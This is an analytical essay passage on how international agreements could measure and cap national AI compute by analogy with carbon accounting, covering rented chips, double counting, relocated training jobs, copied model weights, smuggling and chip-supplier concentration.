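Use is easier to measure for compute than for carbon. British shoppers aren't billed for the emissions behind the goods they buy, so the University of Leeds has to estimate those emissions from trade between industries. Cloud companies, however, commonly charge for AI chips by the hour or second, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably use their billing and technical data to measure how much compute a customer's job consumed and to tell training from inference. Providers would need access to the customer's code to learn which data was used in training.

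Christoph goes further and compares metered compute with emissions at a smokestack. This overstates how directly carbon emissions are measured, since inventories rarely rely on smokestack measurements. A chip-hour bill is closer to a record of fuel sales, which is the part of carbon accounting that works best.

The advantage is still mostly theoretical, because no public account uses the bills. OpenAI has disclosed more than any other developer, but even in its case Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* starts from the electrical capacity of the data centres OpenAI rents, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and converts that into chips. For the other developers it also relies on financial filings and analysts' estimates. Outsiders are still modelling compute use, much as Leeds models the carbon in imports.

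Companies that use their own chips do not need to bill themselves. An analyst at Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's compute, but there is no invoice to confirm it. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to compute that a company supplies to its own laboratory, so that nobody can avoid them by calling the work internal. Companies would then have to keep records they may not have now.

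Adding up bills can also count the same chips more than once. Microsoft rents some chips from specialist cloud companies and rents them out again to its own customers. If 10,000 chips pass through two contracts, the invoices add up to 20,000. Trade statistics have the same problem with components that cross a border twice. In both cases, an account of use has to count only the sale to the last customer. That is easier with a few large cloud companies than with 112 sectors in 11 regions, but only if every reseller reports.

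### Counting a stock that keeps growing

Because chips are a stock and emissions are a flow, an inspector can count the chips in H in a few days, but a power station's annual emissions there are known only at the end of the year. A regulator can therefore enforce a cap on chips by refusing any delivery that would exceed it.

A stock count doesn't measure how much the chips are used. If the developer in R rents 70,000 of them for three months, a count in February might attribute 70,000 chips to R and a count in July might attribute none. Averaged over the year, R's share is 17,500 chips. Governments would have to count chip-hours to get that figure, which would make the measure a flow again.

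*Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*, an online post, draws its models from outside climate policy. It imagines regulators receiving real-time declarations of who possesses each numbered chip, with penalties for undeclared transfers, and lists similar systems for nuclear material, firearms, cars and real estate. These are better models than carbon accounting for tracking who owns chips and where they are, because a chip is an object with a serial number. But a car register doesn't show who has hired a car, and a similar register of chips wouldn't show who was renting them. Carbon accounting is still the more useful model for rental, because it has long dealt with goods made in one place for people in another.

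AI compute can also change much faster than national emissions. Epoch AI's median estimates of OpenAI's compute rise from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. An allowance based on 2023 would have covered 6% of the company's compute two years later. Britain took more than thirty years to halve its territorial emissions, so a 1990 base year remained workable for decades. A base year for compute might be out of date before the treaty took effect.

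Governments could update the base year, or they could set limits per person or as shares of the world total. ICAO has already changed CORSIA's baseline twice, and each revision of a compute base year would reopen the argument over how much compute each country is allowed.

### Copies and relocated jobs

In June 2025 Malaysia's government was checking a report that Chinese engineers had flown in with hard drives full of data to train AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres. According to Fortune (2025), which cites *The Wall Street Journal*, they planned to take the finished models back to China. Counting compute by location would attribute the training to Malaysia, even though only the chips would remain there.

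Consumption-based accounting can assign the emissions from making a steel beam to the country where the beam is used. Training compute is harder to assign this way because a trained model can run in fifty countries at once, and its developer can make another copy without repeating the training. If statisticians divided a training run of 10^26 operations equally among ten countries using the model, each country would be assigned 10^25. If an eleventh country later started using it, the statisticians would have to revise the first ten countries' accounts for a year that had already closed.

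Consumption-based carbon accounts record the emissions from building a hospital once, in the country that builds it, and do not revise that entry when the hospital treats a foreign patient. Training compute could also be counted once, for the country whose developer ordered it. Each copy of the trained model needs its own chips to run, and those operations would be counted in the year they occur.

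But this leaves a gap that accounts for steel don't have. If S trains a model and publishes its weights, or a thief copies them, R gets the model without using any of its compute allowance on training. A cap on R's compute can limit how many copies R runs but can't undo the transfer, so R could stay within its limit every year and still end up with the world's most capable model.

Computing jobs can also move across borders much faster than factories, and customers of AI services can sometimes change the location in a setting. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an Anthropic setting that lets customers keep processing in the United States or allow it anywhere, and similar regional controls from Amazon and Google. TechSpot, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have steadily moved training to data centres in Southeast Asia since April 2025, when the United States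 tightened its chip export controls.

This makes leakage a greater danger than the European evidence on steel and cement would suggest. Still, a job can only move to chips that already exist and are free. Schmid and colleagues assumed that one-fifth of AI data centre capacity is idle. If that were true elsewhere and H banned foreign customers, the developer in R would need data centres with 350,000 H100-equivalents in total to replace its 70,000. Long contracts also tie many customers to a site. Tan says Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new compute for five to seven years.

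The distribution of capacity across countries changes much more slowly. According to *AI climate trajectories*, companies' published plans would raise the American share of AI-oriented capacity only from 67% in 2024 to 73% in 2030. A count by use would not change at all when the developer moved its jobs from H to a neighbouring country. Fast relocation is mainly a problem for a rule based on location, especially if some hosts are outside the agreement.

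### A quantity that governments want

Governments want compute itself, whereas they regard emissions as a by-product of other things they want. CSET describes countries "racing to set up their own domestic compute infrastructure" for growth, security and independence. A government therefore benefits from a larger count of its compute while negotiators are allocating allowances in proportion to existing compute, but from a smaller count once a cap is in force.

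Suppose H and R each choose the rule that suits them when the base year is set, so H reports 100,000 chips by location and R reports 70,000 by use. An agreement then requires both to cut by 20%, which gives them allowances of 80,000 and 56,000, a total of 136,000 when only 100,000 chips exist. If both later switch methods, H reports 30,000 and R reports zero. Together they could add 106,000 chips and still appear to comply with an agreement meant to reduce the number.

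Carbon accounting created the same temptation, as Denmark's request for a higher 1990 figure shows. Climate negotiators limited it by applying any new method to past years too. That rule would also work for H and R if both had accepted the same method at the start. Carbon accounting had the IPCC's guidelines before countries had binding targets, but compute has no agreed method, and governments are already competing for chips.

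Because countries want compute, parts of it can also be easier to count. Governments announce new data centres because they are proud of them, and Richardson and colleagues assembled their dataset largely from news reports and official announcements. But governments announce what they want others to see, including projects that have not been built.

### Secrecy

Some compute is hidden because it was obtained illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. The lower end is close to what indictments and press investigations have already documented, so the main uncertainty is how much smuggling has gone undetected.

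Public records of where compute is located also seem to miss much of China's. *AI climate trajectories* puts published plans for AI-oriented data centres there at 2.5 gigawatts by 2030. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports an estimate that China can already use about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, which would need roughly 3 gigawatts at the ratio of power to chips in Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI. Chinese companies rent some of those chips in other countries, which reduces the power needed in China, but Chinese chips also tend to need more power for the same work.

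National security secrecy has mattered little in emissions accounts, where the missing military fuel is probably a small part of the total. But military use is one of the main reasons governments want to limit each other's compute, so an agreement that exempted defence data centres could leave out the use it was meant to limit.

However, large sites are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and independent estimates can check declarations. ChinaTalk also estimated China's compute from the demand side, by adding up the work that Chinese AI companies do, and got about 2.8 million, close to its supply estimate. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since ChinaTalk says that the demand figure involves a good deal of guessing and that the supply estimate is highly variable. Large errors can cancel out and still produce a close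 match, as with van Velzen and Wit's aviation totals.

### A handful of suppliers

Greenhouse gases come from millions of farms, boilers and cars, but a regulator could count nearly every new AI chip in the world from the sales records of a few companies. Epoch AI's ownership data cover chips from five designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon).

Fossil fuel extraction is also somewhat concentrated, but across more countries than chip production. The United States and Taiwan could probably do most of the counting of chips.

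Counting chips at the point of sale gives a good world total but poor national shares, because the supplier knows the first buyer but chips can pass through several more. The smuggling estimates indicate how many go missing. Because chip supply is concentrated, the United States also has far more power over compute than any oil producer has over carbon. Other governments might accept an American company's sales records as evidence but still refuse to let the US government decide which compute counts as theirs.

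The concentration might not last if foreign data centres turned to Chinese chips to escape American conditions, as some analysts Tan cites expect. So far, China can't supply enough chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.
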